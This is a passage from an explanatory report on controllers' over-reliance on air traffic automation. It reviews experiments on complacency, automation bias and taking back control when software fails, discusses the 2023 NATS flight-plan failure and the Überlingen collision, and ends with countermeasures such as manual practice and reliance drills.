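The software made a large difference at the highest level, where it also reduced participants' average workload from 5.1 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale. At twice the traffic, people working with the software's proposals lost separation less often than the software alone and caused less delay, 35 seconds per resolution compared with 47. Some human judgement therefore seems to have helped, but the software-only figures come from just two runs at each level.

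The simulation was also easier than real control for both the people and the software. Every aircraft had data link, and the participants only had to resolve conflicts. The software that detected conflicts made no errors, unlike the FAA's real conflict probe. Even so, the software alone lost separation about once every nine minutes at triple traffic, which no control centre could accept. Part of the reason may be that Homola had it wait until eight minutes before a predicted loss, while people could act twelve minutes ahead.

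The manual results show a limit on how much traffic a centre can add if it relies on a person to take over. One retired controller gave up during both manual runs at triple traffic, so the averages cover only the other eight participants, who lost separation almost once a minute. They had handled the traffic from the start of the run and had perfect warnings of every conflict. A controller who suddenly took over the same traffic from a digital controller would have neither advantage.

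## How over-reliance on automation arises and how large it is

Over-reliance means depending on automation more than its reliability justifies. It shows only when the software is wrong or fails to give a warning. Nearly all the advice in the acceptance experiments was safe, so a controller who approved every proposal would have done little harm. To measure over-reliance, researchers therefore make an aid fail on purpose and record whether people notice and how long they take. Their results differ widely. An FAA study found no measurable loss of alertness, while a recent Australian study found large increases in missed conflicts.

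### Why controllers check less

Sixteen aircraft form 120 pairs, and a controller can't watch all of them while talking to pilots and neighbouring sectors. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models of monitoring that assume people attend to information according to its value and the effort needed to get it. A reliable aid makes checking less valuable, because a check almost never finds an error.

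Suppose six conflicts arise in a sector every hour. An aid that misses one in ten will miss a conflict about every 100 minutes. An aid that misses one in 1,000 will miss one about every 167 hours, or once in 42 shifts at the American average of four hours handling traffic per shift. A controller who rechecked the whole sector every minute would make 10,000 checks to find that one conflict, and most people would spend some of that time on other work.

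Researchers call it *complacency* when a controller checks an automated function too little because it usually works. Even a hard-working controller can be complacent about one function because other tasks are more pressing.

*Automation bias* refers to the errors that result from over-reliance. In an *error of omission*, the controller misses a problem because the software did not flag it. In an *error of commission*, the controller follows wrong advice. Both can happen with the two crossing aircraft from the earlier examples, A flying east and B flying north, which will pass 2.8 miles apart. Suppose the software uses positions that the aircraft broadcast, and one broadcast position lags behind the aircraft's real position.

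If A's reported position is 3.5 miles behind its true position, the software calculates that the two aircraft will pass 5.3 miles apart and gives no alert. The radar display still shows both aircraft in their true positions, so a controller who scanned the crossing could find the conflict, but one who looked only at flagged pairs would miss it, which is an error of omission.

If B's reported position is two miles behind instead, the software detects a conflict and proposes turning B 15 degrees to the left. It calculates that this will leave 5.8 miles between the aircraft, but they will actually pass 4.2 miles apart. A controller who approves the turn makes an error of commission. The controller can at least examine this advice, whereas a missing alert looks the same as safe traffic.

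### Why the remaining failures get harder to catch

*The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, a NASA talk by Wickens (2021), compares automation to a tree that helps while it stands and hurts when it falls. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, and it concerns how much of the job the software does. An earlier meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that as software took over more, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and responded worse to failures.

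Higher reliability can have a similar effect, because people get less practice at finding failures and less reason to look for them. Suppose 1,000 conflicts arise. If an aid misses 10% of them, the controller is used to finding missed conflicts and catches 90 of the 100, so ten go unnoticed. If a better aid misses only 1%, the controller has almost stopped looking and catches five of the ten, so five go unnoticed.

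The controller's catch rate has fallen from 90% to 50%, yet the number of unnoticed conflicts has halved. Even if the controller caught nothing with the better aid, no more conflicts would go unnoticed than with the old one. But the provider may still assume the old catch rate, and so expect one unnoticed conflict in 1,000 when the actual figure is five. Calculations that multiply the software's failure rate by a fixed human failure rate make this mistake, because the human rate depends on the software's.

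A gradual decline in an automated aid's reliability may be harder to notice than a sudden failure. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* describes an experiment in which 60 people worked with an aid that was initially correct either 75% or 90% of the time. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. People were less likely to report a small drop when the aid had started at 90%.

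People may respond more to how many errors they see than to how much the error rate changes, which could explain why participants with the more accurate aid did not find its decline easier to notice. When a 90% accurate aid drops to 85%, its errors rise by half, from 10 to 15 in 100. When a 75% accurate aid drops to 70%, its errors rise by only a fifth, from 25 to 30, but it still makes twice as many as the better aid. The experiment did not involve air traffic, but it suggests that a centre should monitor the accuracy of its software with statistics as well as rely on controllers' impressions.

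### Experienced controllers and a failing conflict aid

*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) provides some of the most relevant evidence because its participants were experienced, fully qualified controllers. The simulations used Free Flight, a concept in which pilots choose their own heading, altitude and speed and are mainly responsible for staying apart. Controllers manage traffic flow and step in only if two aircraft come too close. An aid helped the participants detect conflicts.

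In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers detected a particular conflict better without it. They had the skill to find the conflict, so the aid seems to have changed where they looked.

The result covers only the detection of one conflict, and Free Flight gives controllers fewer reasons to follow each aircraft than today's system does. A controller who has given an aircraft its last three instructions probably knows more about it than one who has only watched it. But the Free Flight controller's job resembles that of the supervisor in the European plans, so the finding may apply better to the future job than to the present one.

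### When the simple aid fails too

One possible safeguard is to keep a simple aid running alongside a stronger one. For example, if software resolves conflicts by itself, the display could still highlight the aircraft involved so that a person can see when a conflict remains. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) tested this with 192 people in simulated air traffic control in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*.

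The simple aid highlighted conflicts and near-misses, but participants resolved the conflicts by hand. The stronger aid resolved conflicts automatically. Some participants had one aid and some had both, and the automation failed once during the session. The table shows how often each group missed that failure relative to the group that had only the stronger aid.

| Aids available | What failed | Share who missed the failure |
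|---|---|---|
| Stronger aid only | Stronger aid | Basis for comparison |
| Both | Stronger aid only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

When the highlighting kept working, participants who had it detected the stronger aid's failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those without it. Two jets flying head-on would come almost six miles closer in that time. But when both aids failed, the highlighting made participants more likely to miss the conflict. Bowden and colleagues conclude that participants relied too much on the highlighting to show them where to look.

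The worst result came from people who had only the simple aid, which is hard to explain with the lumberjack analogy. They resolved conflicts by hand, so they should have been more involved than people who watched software do it. They may have treated the highlighted pairs as a complete list of work and ignored the other aircraft, whereas people with only the stronger aid had no such list.

This matters for the lower automation levels, which planners and officials tend to present as safe because the human still decides. Highlighting is part of the information stages of the job, but it can determine what the human makes decisions about. The National Research Council's panel made the same point in 1998 about displays that grey out or hide aircraft.

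A provider that installs two aids to back each other up also needs to know whether they can fail together. If both take positions from the same broadcasts, the lagging report in the example above would make both wrong at once. If the highlighting used radar positions instead, it would be a better safeguard, although it could still fail in other ways.

### Repeated failures

Many of the same researchers found a different pattern when the aid failed more often. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students control simulated traffic for three half-hour periods. For half of them, software moved an aircraft up 1,000 feet when it found a conflict. For the other half, software highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students judged which pairs were real conflicts.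 Both aids dealt with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six.

Students with the stronger aid took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, as the lumberjack analogy predicts, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many they resolved. With six failures in 90 minutes, both groups had good reason to keep looking at aircraft that the software had not dealt with. Bowden and colleagues' experiment had only one failure, so participants could not learn from an earlier one.

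Workload and fatigue mattered as well. The students rated their workload, fatigue and trust every three minutes on a ten-point scale. They were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their workload rating was one point above their own average, and 1.4 times less likely when their fatigue rating rose by one point. In the FAA's rerouting experiment, an unreliable aid also hurt novices' performance most when they were busy.

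Software that takes over some of a controller's tasks can free attention for checking. But if the provider then puts more aircraft in the sector, which is the aim of the capacity plans, the controller may have no more time to check than before and will also have less practice at the automated tasks.

### The FAA study that found no loss of alertness

In the late 1980s the FAA was planning software that would detect conflicts and suggest solutions, and its researchers expected people to depend on it too much. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, tested this on 40 university students with no controller training. Each student watched 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours.

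The aircraft flew along two routes that did not cross. Sometimes two aircraft on the same route had the same altitude, and the student had to spot this by comparing the numbers beside them. Half the students had an aid that announced such pairs. It missed two of the 24 pairs, one in the first half hour and one near the end. The researchers had warned the students that the aid would miss a few and that finding these was an important part of their job. The table shows how the two groups did on the pairs the aid missed.

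| | With the aid | Without an aid |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Average time to find, first half hour | 28.2 seconds | 14.1 seconds |
| Average time to find, near the end | 26.0 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

The two groups found almost the same number, and their ratings of attentiveness, tiredness and boredom did not differ significantly. To see whether the students kept scanning, the researchers sometimes replaced an aircraft's altitude with three Xs. Students with the aid noticed this as quickly as the others, and no more slowly after two hours. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted that the aid would do the most damage towards the end, but found no sign of this.

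But students with the aid took twice as long to find the first pair it missed as students without one. A few very slow students accounted for part of this difference. By the second failure the difference had nearly vanished, mainly because the students without an aid had become slower.

The study also had too few failures to settle the question. With only 40 chances per group, it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in detection. Watching a screen for two hours led to errors in both groups. All nine misses came in the last half hour, when the students with the aid missed five of 20 pairs and those without it missed four.

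The aid was very useful when it worked. Students located the pairs it announced in 6.6 seconds on average, compared with 19.8 seconds without it in the first hour and 30.4 in the second. Over all 24 pairs, including the two it missed, students averaged about 8 seconds with the aid and about 25 without it.

Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the students they tested stayed alert because they saw themselves as the backup and took the job seriously. They warned against applying the result to future systems that would fail much less often, and called for long field studies in which researchers introduce rare failures under realistic conditions.

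### Imperfect aids that still beat none

Other experiments have found that people do better with a flawed aid than with none. In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, Trapsilawati and colleagues (2016) divided 24 participants into medium-traffic and heavy-traffic groups. Each participant worked by hand, with a reliable resolution aid, and with two versions of an unreliable aid, which differed in how much time participants had before a secondary conflict.

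The aid improved performance and reduced workload compared with manual work, in both traffic groups and even when it was unreliable. It did not reduce situation awareness, the participants' current understanding of the traffic. The researchers limit this conclusion to aids that are reliable enough to help at all.

The wider literature also contains few examples of harmful aids. In Rein and colleagues' combined analysis of 12 experiments, only two had results in which people did worse with an aid than without one, and both came from the same research group and used a similar task. Without those two experiments, the researchers could not have estimated a minimum reliability.

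Rovira and Parasuraman tested two conflict-detection aids with certified controllers. An aid that was 67% reliable, and missed conflicts but gave no false alarms, made almost no difference to performance. An aid that was 75% reliable, and gave false alarms but missed no conflicts, improved performance by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Because the aids differed in both reliability and type of error, the comparison does not show which mattered more.

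These results are compatible with Metzger and Parasuraman's finding because they address a different question. Suppose a controller working alone finds 90 of 100 conflicts. An aid finds 95, and the controller catches only two of the other five because the aid has weakened the habit of scanning. Together they find 97, but the controller finds only 40% of the conflicts the aid misses, compared with 90% of all conflicts when working alone. The average across all conflicts therefore improves despite the over-reliance.

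Which result matters more depends on which conflicts the aid misses. If the misses are random, the higher total is a fair measure of safety. If the aid misses the fast, close or unusual conflicts, a few additional misses could outweigh many routine successes.

### Trust and use

People can also rely on software too little. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect software to be perfect and give each error too much weight.

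There is little good evidence that trust questionnaires can identify controllers who rely too much on an aid. In Trapsilawati and colleagues' experiment, participants trusted the aid less when it was unreliable but depended on it just as much. A person may distrust an aid and still use it because the alternative is too much work.

Unexpectedly, Griffiths and colleagues also found that when a student's trust rose one point above that student's average, the student was 1.36 times more likely to resolve a conflict that the software missed. They suggest that trust may reflect how well people can predict what an aid will do. A student who has learned which conflicts the software handles can trust it on those and watch for the rest. The relationship is uncertain, however, because their earlier experiment found that rising trust slowed people down, and the new one did not reproduce this.

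The same students trusted the software that resolved conflicts nearly a standard deviation more than the software that highlighted them, even though both missed the same six conflicts. This may be because the highlighting software also marked 18 near-misses that needed no action, which could have made it look less accurate. Researchers call trust *calibrated* when it matches actual reliability. Measuring calibration requires comparing what people do when the aid is right with what they do when it is wrong.

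### A display for spotting faulty data

The lagging positions in the examples above are realistic. Some studies have found aircraft broadcasting positions up to 7.5 miles from where radar showed them, which is more than the separation minimum. Researchers tested whether a better version of the solution-space diagram could help people notice such discrepancies.

Each wedge in the diagram points roughly towards the aircraft that causes it. If the software draws the wedge from a lagging broadcast, it points to where the aircraft was rather than where radar shows it now. An attentive person can notice the mismatch, but in heavy traffic the wedges overlap, making it hard to tell which belongs to which aircraft. When the aircraft is more than about 50 miles away, the difference is too small to see.

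The participants were 16 aerospace students and staff who knew the diagram well but had never worked as controllers. Half used a version in which pointing at an aircraft highlighted its wedge and clicking on a wedge highlighted its aircraft. All of them supervised software that gave four pieces of advice per run and carried out each one after 30 seconds unless they rejected it. In half of the measured runs, one aircraft's broadcast position lagged by 7.5 miles, which made three of the four pieces of advice wrong. The participants knew such errors could occur.

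In complex traffic, significantly more participants with the linked display identified the faulty aircraft and explained what was wrong with it. In simpler traffic the difference was not significant. The linked display did not significantly increase how often participants rejected the wrong advice, which both groups often accepted. Only three of the 16 participants rejected nearly all of it.

The simulator's rules could also explain this apparently severe automation bias. Participants could steer an aircraft only after the software had given advice about it and they had either accepted or rejected that advice. Ten of the 16 mainly used the buttons to take control and then applied their own solution. The accept button was also above the reject button, which may have encouraged them to accept. Counting accepted errors would have overstated how many participants believed the wrong advice. The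 researchers avoided this by asking participants to think aloud.

The linked display also made some people slower, because they inspected more aircraft. In live traffic, that extra checking would take time from other tasks. The results support giving controllers a way to compare the software's picture with radar, but eight people in each group are too few to show how much it would help.

### From students to working controllers

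The Australian and early FAA experiments used students or other people without a controller's experience. Working controllers have practised scanning traffic for years and know which crossings in their sector cause trouble, so they may catch more failures. They may also recognise advice that makes no sense, as the FAA's controllers did with wrong-way altitudes. Metzger and Parasuraman's result shows that experience does not eliminate over-reliance, but one experiment is not enough to establish how much experience reduces it.

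The rate of failures may matter more. Griffiths and colleagues' software failed on one conflict in five, and the FAA's aid missed two pairs in two hours. An operational system that failed so often would soon be withdrawn. Controllers might work with a good one for months without seeing a failure, and no session leader would remind them to expect one. In this respect, the experiments probably underestimate complacency.

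Scripted failures are also unusually simple, with the software missing one conflict while everything else works and traffic is ordinary. A real failure may come in a storm, when predictions are worse and the controller is busy, or it may affect every aircraft whose data pass through a faulty computer. Griffiths and colleagues' workload result suggests that people would catch fewer failures in these conditions, which the researchers did not test.

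Real centres have safeguards that most of the experiments leave out. A second controller may notice what the first has missed. In the example of the lagging position, a short-term alert that used radar would still flash in the last two minutes, and the cockpit equipment would act after that. Controllers also have a stronger motive to pay attention, because their mistakes can kill people, whereas a student who missed a conflict heard an alert and risked part of a bonus of at most 20 Australian dollars. Even so, Thackray and Touchstone's motivated students missed about a fifth of the unannounced pairs after an hour and a half.

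The percentages from these experiments are therefore poor estimates of what would happen in a control centre. The experiments are more useful for comparing designs. An aid that directs people's attention also affects where they don't look, and testing two displays on the same or similar participants can show which one leaves more failures unnoticed.

### What working controllers report

*The impact of air traffic management automation on the human performance* (Hendrikse, 2025) surveyed controllers about their experience. Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, wrote it as a doctoral thesis in law at the University of Cape Town. The survey originated in South Africa, but its participants also came from the United States, Canada, Europe, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates.

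Hendrikse's article for allAfrica in August 2026 lists complacency, over-reliance and fading manual skills among the survey's main findings. According to the thesis abstract, these came from a review of earlier research, and the survey showed that controllers follow procedures even when these are inaccurate, that automation failures greatly increase their workload, and that most do not trust AI to control traffic without them. The University of Cape Town's *UCT study highlights aviation legislation gaps that could impact flight safety* (2025) quotes Hendrikse as saying that controllers did report becoming too trusting. Some may well have said so, but the survey is not independent proof of over-reliance.

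It was a qualitative survey, which can reveal problems that experimenters have not thought of. It cannot measure how common those problems are or how often they lead to errors. Complacency is especially hard to study with a survey because people are unlikely to remember failures they never noticed.

The article also reports that accidents in South African general aviation (mostly private and other non-airline flying) rose by 69% in 2021–2022 compared with the year before, and incidents rose by 77%. These figures are weak evidence about controllers' software, because people flew less in the earlier year, during the pandemic, and many such accidents are unrelated to air traffic control. More reports from controllers in 2023–2024 could mean more problems or a greater willingness to report them.

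Most participants in the survey said their systems did not work well together and that they used non-standard procedures or manual steps to get around the limitations. According to Hendrikse, this led to incidents such as reduced separation. For example, a controller who types a false value to silence one tool may cause the next tool to miss a conflict. Experiments that test one new aid on an otherwise clean display would not reveal this kind of failure.

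No participant could say where their organisation already used AI, although most distrusted it. Some uses are in flow planning, such as the path predictions at Maastricht, which a controller there might depend on without seeing them. Controllers can't adjust how closely they check a function if they don't know that it exists or what data it uses.

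## Taking back control when automation fails

When software fails, the controller has to notice the failure, rebuild a picture of the traffic, decide what to do and get an instruction to a pilot. In the 1990s, members of a House aviation subcommittee feared that automation would marginalise controllers until they could no longer act as a backup in a disruption. The National Academies then set up a panel at the FAA's request, and its 1998 report argued for human-centred automation.

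### How much time there is

In the earlier example of two crossing aircraft, A is flying east and B north, and they are 4 minutes 45 seconds from their closest approach. If a digital controller is handling both and fails just before it instructs B to turn 15 degrees right, the aircraft will lose separation after 4 minutes 23 seconds unless someone intervenes. The human controller has less time than that to act. B passes 9.8 miles from A if it turns immediately, and each minute of delay reduces that distance by about 1.5 miles. To keep five miles of separation, B must begin the turn within 3 minutes 16 seconds. If the crew takes 30 seconds to react, the controller must give the instruction within 2 minutes 46 seconds.

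A bigger turn or a level change leaves a little more time. The last column of the table covers the case where the software fails silently and the first sign of trouble is the short-term alert, two minutes before the loss of separation.

| Instruction to B | Controller must speak within | Time left once the short-term alert flashes |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 15 degrees right | 2 min 46 s | 23 s |
| Descend 1,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute | 3 min 23 s | 60 s |
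| Turn 30 degrees right | 3 min 29 s | 66 s |

These figures ignore the time the turn itself takes and assume that the lower level is free.

### Four steps, each slower for a supervisor

*Noticing* a failure is easier for someone who gave the last instruction. A controller who has just told an aircraft to turn watches for the turn and notices if it doesn't happen, while a supervisor has sent nothing and expects nothing in particular. This difference disappears if the software sounds an alarm when it stops, so a failure with an alarm is much safer than a silent one. Engagement seems to help with silent failures. In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, some students used software that resolved conflicts by itself. Those who rated their engagement one point above the group's average resolved the conflicts it missed 3.4 seconds faster.

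To rebuild the picture, a controller must learn more than where the aircraft are. DLR's digital controller turns each planned path into a list of timed instructions, so when it stops, some remain unsent. An aircraft may be flying 15 degrees off its route because the instruction to turn back never went out. A person who had issued the first turn would remember the second. When controllers relieve each other in busy traffic, as they do every day, the one leaving briefs the one arriving, but a controller taking over from a crashed program gets no briefing.

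*Deciding* is faster for a controller who only has to adjust an existing plan for the next ten minutes. *Instructing* takes longest when the failure has also disabled the data link. If a radio call and the pilot's reply take ten seconds, speaking once to each of ten aircraft takes 100 seconds, more than the last column of the table allows in total. A person who had been controlling all along would have fewer calls to make, since most of the aircraft would already have safe instructions.

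### What controllers lose by watching

Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, tested the second step at the FAA's technical centre. Sixteen working controllers from 12 American centres each worked four half-hour runs in an invented sector. They controlled the traffic as usual in two runs and watched recorded traffic that an expert had controlled in the other two. A new aircraft arrived every minute in busy runs and every two minutes in light runs.

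The researchers telephoned the controllers with questions, such as which of two aircraft was higher, and timed the answers. The radar picture stayed on, so the test measured how quickly controllers could find information rather than what they had memorised. When monitoring busy traffic, controllers took about twice as long to answer questions about the present situation as in any other condition. Answer times did not differ for questions about the future, such as which aircraft would reach a point first. The controllers were then asked to put the labels back on the aircraft from memory, and they got more right after controlling traffic than after monitoring it.

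The controllers did not notice the loss. They rated their awareness about equally in both roles and their workload lower when they watched. A supervisor who feels well informed and comfortable has little reason to look harder or to tell the manager that something is wrong.

The controllers in this experiment never had to take over, and they knew that the recorded aircraft would never follow their plans. Willems and Truitt suggest that this gave them less motive to plan. A supervisor responsible for the traffic would have that motive, so the loss in practice could be smaller. It could also be larger, since half an hour is short compared with years of supervision.

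*The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection Performance* (Claudatos, 2018) describes an earlier experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) that came closer to the takeover itself. In one condition, controllers could issue instructions. In the other, they looked for conflicts without resolving them, while still doing routine jobs such as handovers between sectors. They found as many conflicts when they only monitored, but in heavy traffic they found them much later. Metzger and Parasuraman called this the "cost of passive monitoring". Unlike Willems and Truitt, they found no difference in workload between the two conditions.

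In Claudatos's own analysis, eight retired controllers marked conflicts in a simulated Cleveland sector, with or without software to handle routine check-ins and handovers. When traffic rose by 20%, detection became significantly worse only without the software. But detection was slowest with the software and lighter traffic, perhaps because the controllers had too little to do. Automating routine tasks may therefore help in a busy sector and harm in a quiet one.

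Workload also jumps when people take back control. Claudatos reviews a study of six railway signallers, whose average workload was lowest when software set the routes. Their workload also rose most sharply after a disruption in that condition, which the researchers attributed to the effort of getting back into the task. People supervising a simulated life-support system showed the same pattern when the software made most of the decisions.

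### Does it matter who finds the conflict?

NASA's Ames Research Center tested the third step, deciding, in May 2015. Eight retired controllers resolved conflicts under two conditions. In one, they watched the radar and pressed a key when they saw a conflict. In the other, the screen stayed empty until software detected a conflict, then showed all the traffic with the conflicting pair highlighted. Mercer, Gomez and colleagues report in *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task* that controllers issued an instruction within 30 seconds in 59% of cases when they had found the conflict themselves, and in 49% when the software had found it. At the higher traffic level, the figures were 64% and 51%.

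This apparent cost of leaving detection to software shrank in a second analysis. In *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, Mercer, Gabets and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the hour-long runs, leaving out the 20-minute ones. The shares were then 53% and 51%. Responses were faster when the software did the detecting, averaging 45 seconds compared with 68, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Controllers answered questions about the traffic equally accurately in both conditions, but about a second more slowly when they had not been searching for conflicts.

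Average response time is a poor measure here because controllers can delay a response deliberately. Screen recordings showed that controllers who had found a conflict themselves held back an instruction to fit it into a larger plan, and many acted with less than 200 seconds to go. With the screen that switched on, they tended to fix the problem at once. Leaving detection to software seems to have changed how these controllers solved conflicts more than how quickly they solved them.

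Two flaws in the experiment may also have favoured the condition in which controllers found the conflicts themselves, which could explain part of the gap between 59% and 49%. When the software made the traffic reappear, the labels were more cluttered, and sorting them out could slow a response. When controllers found the conflicts themselves, anyone who forgot to press the key at once would look faster than they were. More important for takeovers, the software in this experiment was working, so it announced the conflict and pointed to the pair of aircraft. A controller whose software has stopped must find the conflicts first. If about half of all instructions take longer than 30 seconds even with that help, the 23 seconds in the table are not enough, although controllers who had several minutes to act had no need to hurry.

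### Skill loss

A controller can update an out-of-date mental picture of the traffic in minutes, but recovering lost skill may take weeks of training. After years of supervising automation, a controller might know exactly where ten aircraft are and still struggle to keep them apart by hand. Someone trained after the software arrived might never have learned to do it at full speed.

IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, uses EASA's term "proficiency decay" for the deterioration of skills through lack of recent practice. IFATCA's *System-Based Licence Policy Review* (2025), a paper for its annual conference, names resolving conflicts by hand and deciding under pressure as the skills most at risk. It recommends simulator training and manual exercises, and says controllers need to be able to recognise failing equipment and need a way to switch it off.

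The paper proposes making permanent a policy against licences that authorise controllers "based solely on the automation, equipment and/or systems utilised". The proposal responds directly to the European plan to tie a controller's competence to the system rather than to particular sectors. IFATCA argues that when automation fails, controllers rely on their knowledge of local traffic flows, terrain, trouble spots and nearby airfields. The argument holds because the system that would otherwise supply this knowledge has failed, although IFATCA, as a federation of controllers, has an interest in keeping the knowledge valuable.

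IFATCA gives no measurements of how much skill controllers lose, or how fast, and the experiments described here were too short to provide any, lasting only hours or days. Measuring the loss would require testing how well the same controllers handle traffic by hand before their centre introduces the software and again a year or two later, and comparing them with controllers at a centre that had not changed. Until someone reports such a comparison, the size of the problem and the amount of practice needed to prevent it are matters of judgement.

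### Fifty flights an hour and one person

More traffic makes every step of a takeover harder. DLR's figure for a human working with a digital controller is 125% of declared capacity, while one person with new tools managed 80%. In a sector with a declared capacity of 40 flights an hour, those figures mean 50 and 32 flights. If the digital controller stops, the person left at the position has 56% more traffic than DLR showed one person handling.

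If each flight spends 12 minutes in the sector, a rate of 50 flights an hour puts ten aircraft there at once, compared with six or seven at 32 an hour. At the higher rate, a new aircraft enters every 72 seconds. If the neighbouring sectors could stop all entries immediately, the number would fall from ten to six in about five minutes. If they needed ten minutes to organise this, eight more aircraft would enter first. Holding flights on the ground helps only later, because flights an hour away have already taken off. In the first hour, the neighbouring sectors would have to reroute or delay 18 of the 50 flights.

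Calling in a second controller would still leave the sector ten flights an hour over the two-person team's declared capacity of 40, and centres use single-controller operation mainly because they lack the second person. One controller's capacity of 32 flights also depends on the new tools and on data link. If the same fault disabled those too, one person could handle an estimated 62.5% of what a team can, or 25 flights an hour, which is half the traffic in the sector.

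The arithmetic somewhat overstates the problem. Eighty per cent was the highest load in that DLR trial, not the point at which controllers could no longer cope, and experienced people can work above capacity for a while. A provider would need to know how far above and for how long. The obvious way to find out is to stop the digital controller without warning in a simulator, at 50 flights an hour, and record what happens in the next 15 minutes.

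### Britain, August 2023

On 28 August 2023, the software that NATS uses to process flight plans for British airspace failed. Controllers could still see and talk to every aircraft, so the failure affected planning data and not separation, but it shows what happens when people have to do a fast program's work by hand. The Civil Aviation Authority, Britain's aviation regulator, appointed an independent panel, which reported its findings in *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

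The trigger was a valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. The software had to find where the flight would enter and leave British airspace. It found the entry point, then tried two exit points and correctly rejected them because they were not in the plan the airline had filed. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The filed plan did contain DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the software placed the flight's exit from British airspace long before its entry.

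The program treated this as corrupt data and shut itself down, as its designers intended, so that no false information would reach controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down for the same reason. This all took about 20 seconds.

Staff then typed in flight plans by hand. The main centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for this, enough to correct the few plans that the software normally rejects. Staff at the Prestwick centre had no training in entering complete plans. Manual entry handled about 60 plans an hour, compared with around 800 an hour for the software in a busy period. The failure disrupted travel for more than 700,000 people, and the panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

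The failure caused no reported safety incidents. Flow managers at NATS and EUROCONTROL cut departures to what the remaining process could support, so controllers never had more aircraft than they could handle. The panel called this a significant achievement by the staff. It was possible because the flights were still at the gate, whereas if a digital controller failed, its aircraft would already be in the sector.

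The backup applied the same logic to the same data, so it protected against a broken computer but not against an unusual input. A second copy of a digital controller would have the same weakness. The shutdown was also far broader than the problem, which was a single flight plan. NATS already had people correcting rejected plans by hand, and if the software had passed them this plan and continued processing the rest, few passengers would have noticed.

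### Überlingen, July 2002

When two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, by contrast, traffic was light, but the controller had lost several layers of support at once. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were on crossing tracks at 36,000 feet, under the control of the Zurich centre. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

One of the two controllers on duty was resting, which was normal practice at night. Technicians were working on the equipment, and the radar system was running in a reduced mode that did not show the short-term alert on the display. The main telephone lines were out of service. The other controller was moving between two workstations because a late Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen, and was trying to telephone that airport. Controllers at Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own equipment but could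 not reach Zurich by telephone.

The Zurich controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. German investigators found that this was too late to ensure the required separation. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance systems instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed this instruction, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

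The accident is weak evidence about monitoring, because this controller was not supervising software and had not grown complacent about it. It is strong evidence about the risk of staffing a sector only for normal conditions. Work on the equipment had disabled the telephone and the flashing display, and the centre's staffing had left no colleague at the second workstation. With any one of these in place, somebody might have acted a minute earlier. The controller's late instruction was also worse than none, because it contradicted the cockpit equipment. A controller who takes over from automation in the last minute could do the same.

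### Countermeasures

Regular manual practice is the least controversial remedy, but live traffic is a poor setting for it. While controllers practise, the sector can accept only the traffic they can handle by hand, so managers will choose quiet hours, when practice is least useful. A simulator can present 50 flights an hour and stop the software at an awkward moment. One hour of practice a week would take about 5% of the roughly 20 hours a week that an average American controller spends handling traffic, which is manageable, but still a loss for a centre that is short of staff.

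Unannounced tests are more contentious. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose that organisations secretly plant mistakes in an AI system's advice to see whether people reject them, much as companies send staff fake scam emails. Their examples come from other fields, mainly medicine. An unannounced drill during normal work gives the most realistic result but carries the most risk. They advise more caution where people work under time pressure or cannot undo a decision. Where the stakes are too high, they would confine drills to a training environment.

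Separating aircraft fits that description, so planted instructions should be used only in the simulator. Even there, Hunter and colleagues' method suits level 2, where a controller approves each proposal, better than level 4, where there is no advice to reject. A level 4 drill would have to include a conflict that the software leaves unsolved without alerting the controller. Such drills would also expose controllers to more failures than they would see with a reliable system, which should keep them watching for problems. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills can make staff anxious or teach them to distrust good advice, and recommend a debriefing after each one.

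A third approach changes how much of the work the software does according to the controller's state. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* describes a system that estimates a controller's vigilance from brain signals and eye movements and adjusts the level of automation in response. This approach suits quiet periods, when giving tasks back to controllers may restore their attention. But it needs signals that reliably predict performance, and questionnaires, at least, do not yet provide them. Griffiths and colleagues could not reproduce their own earlier findings about how fatigue and trust affect a takeover.

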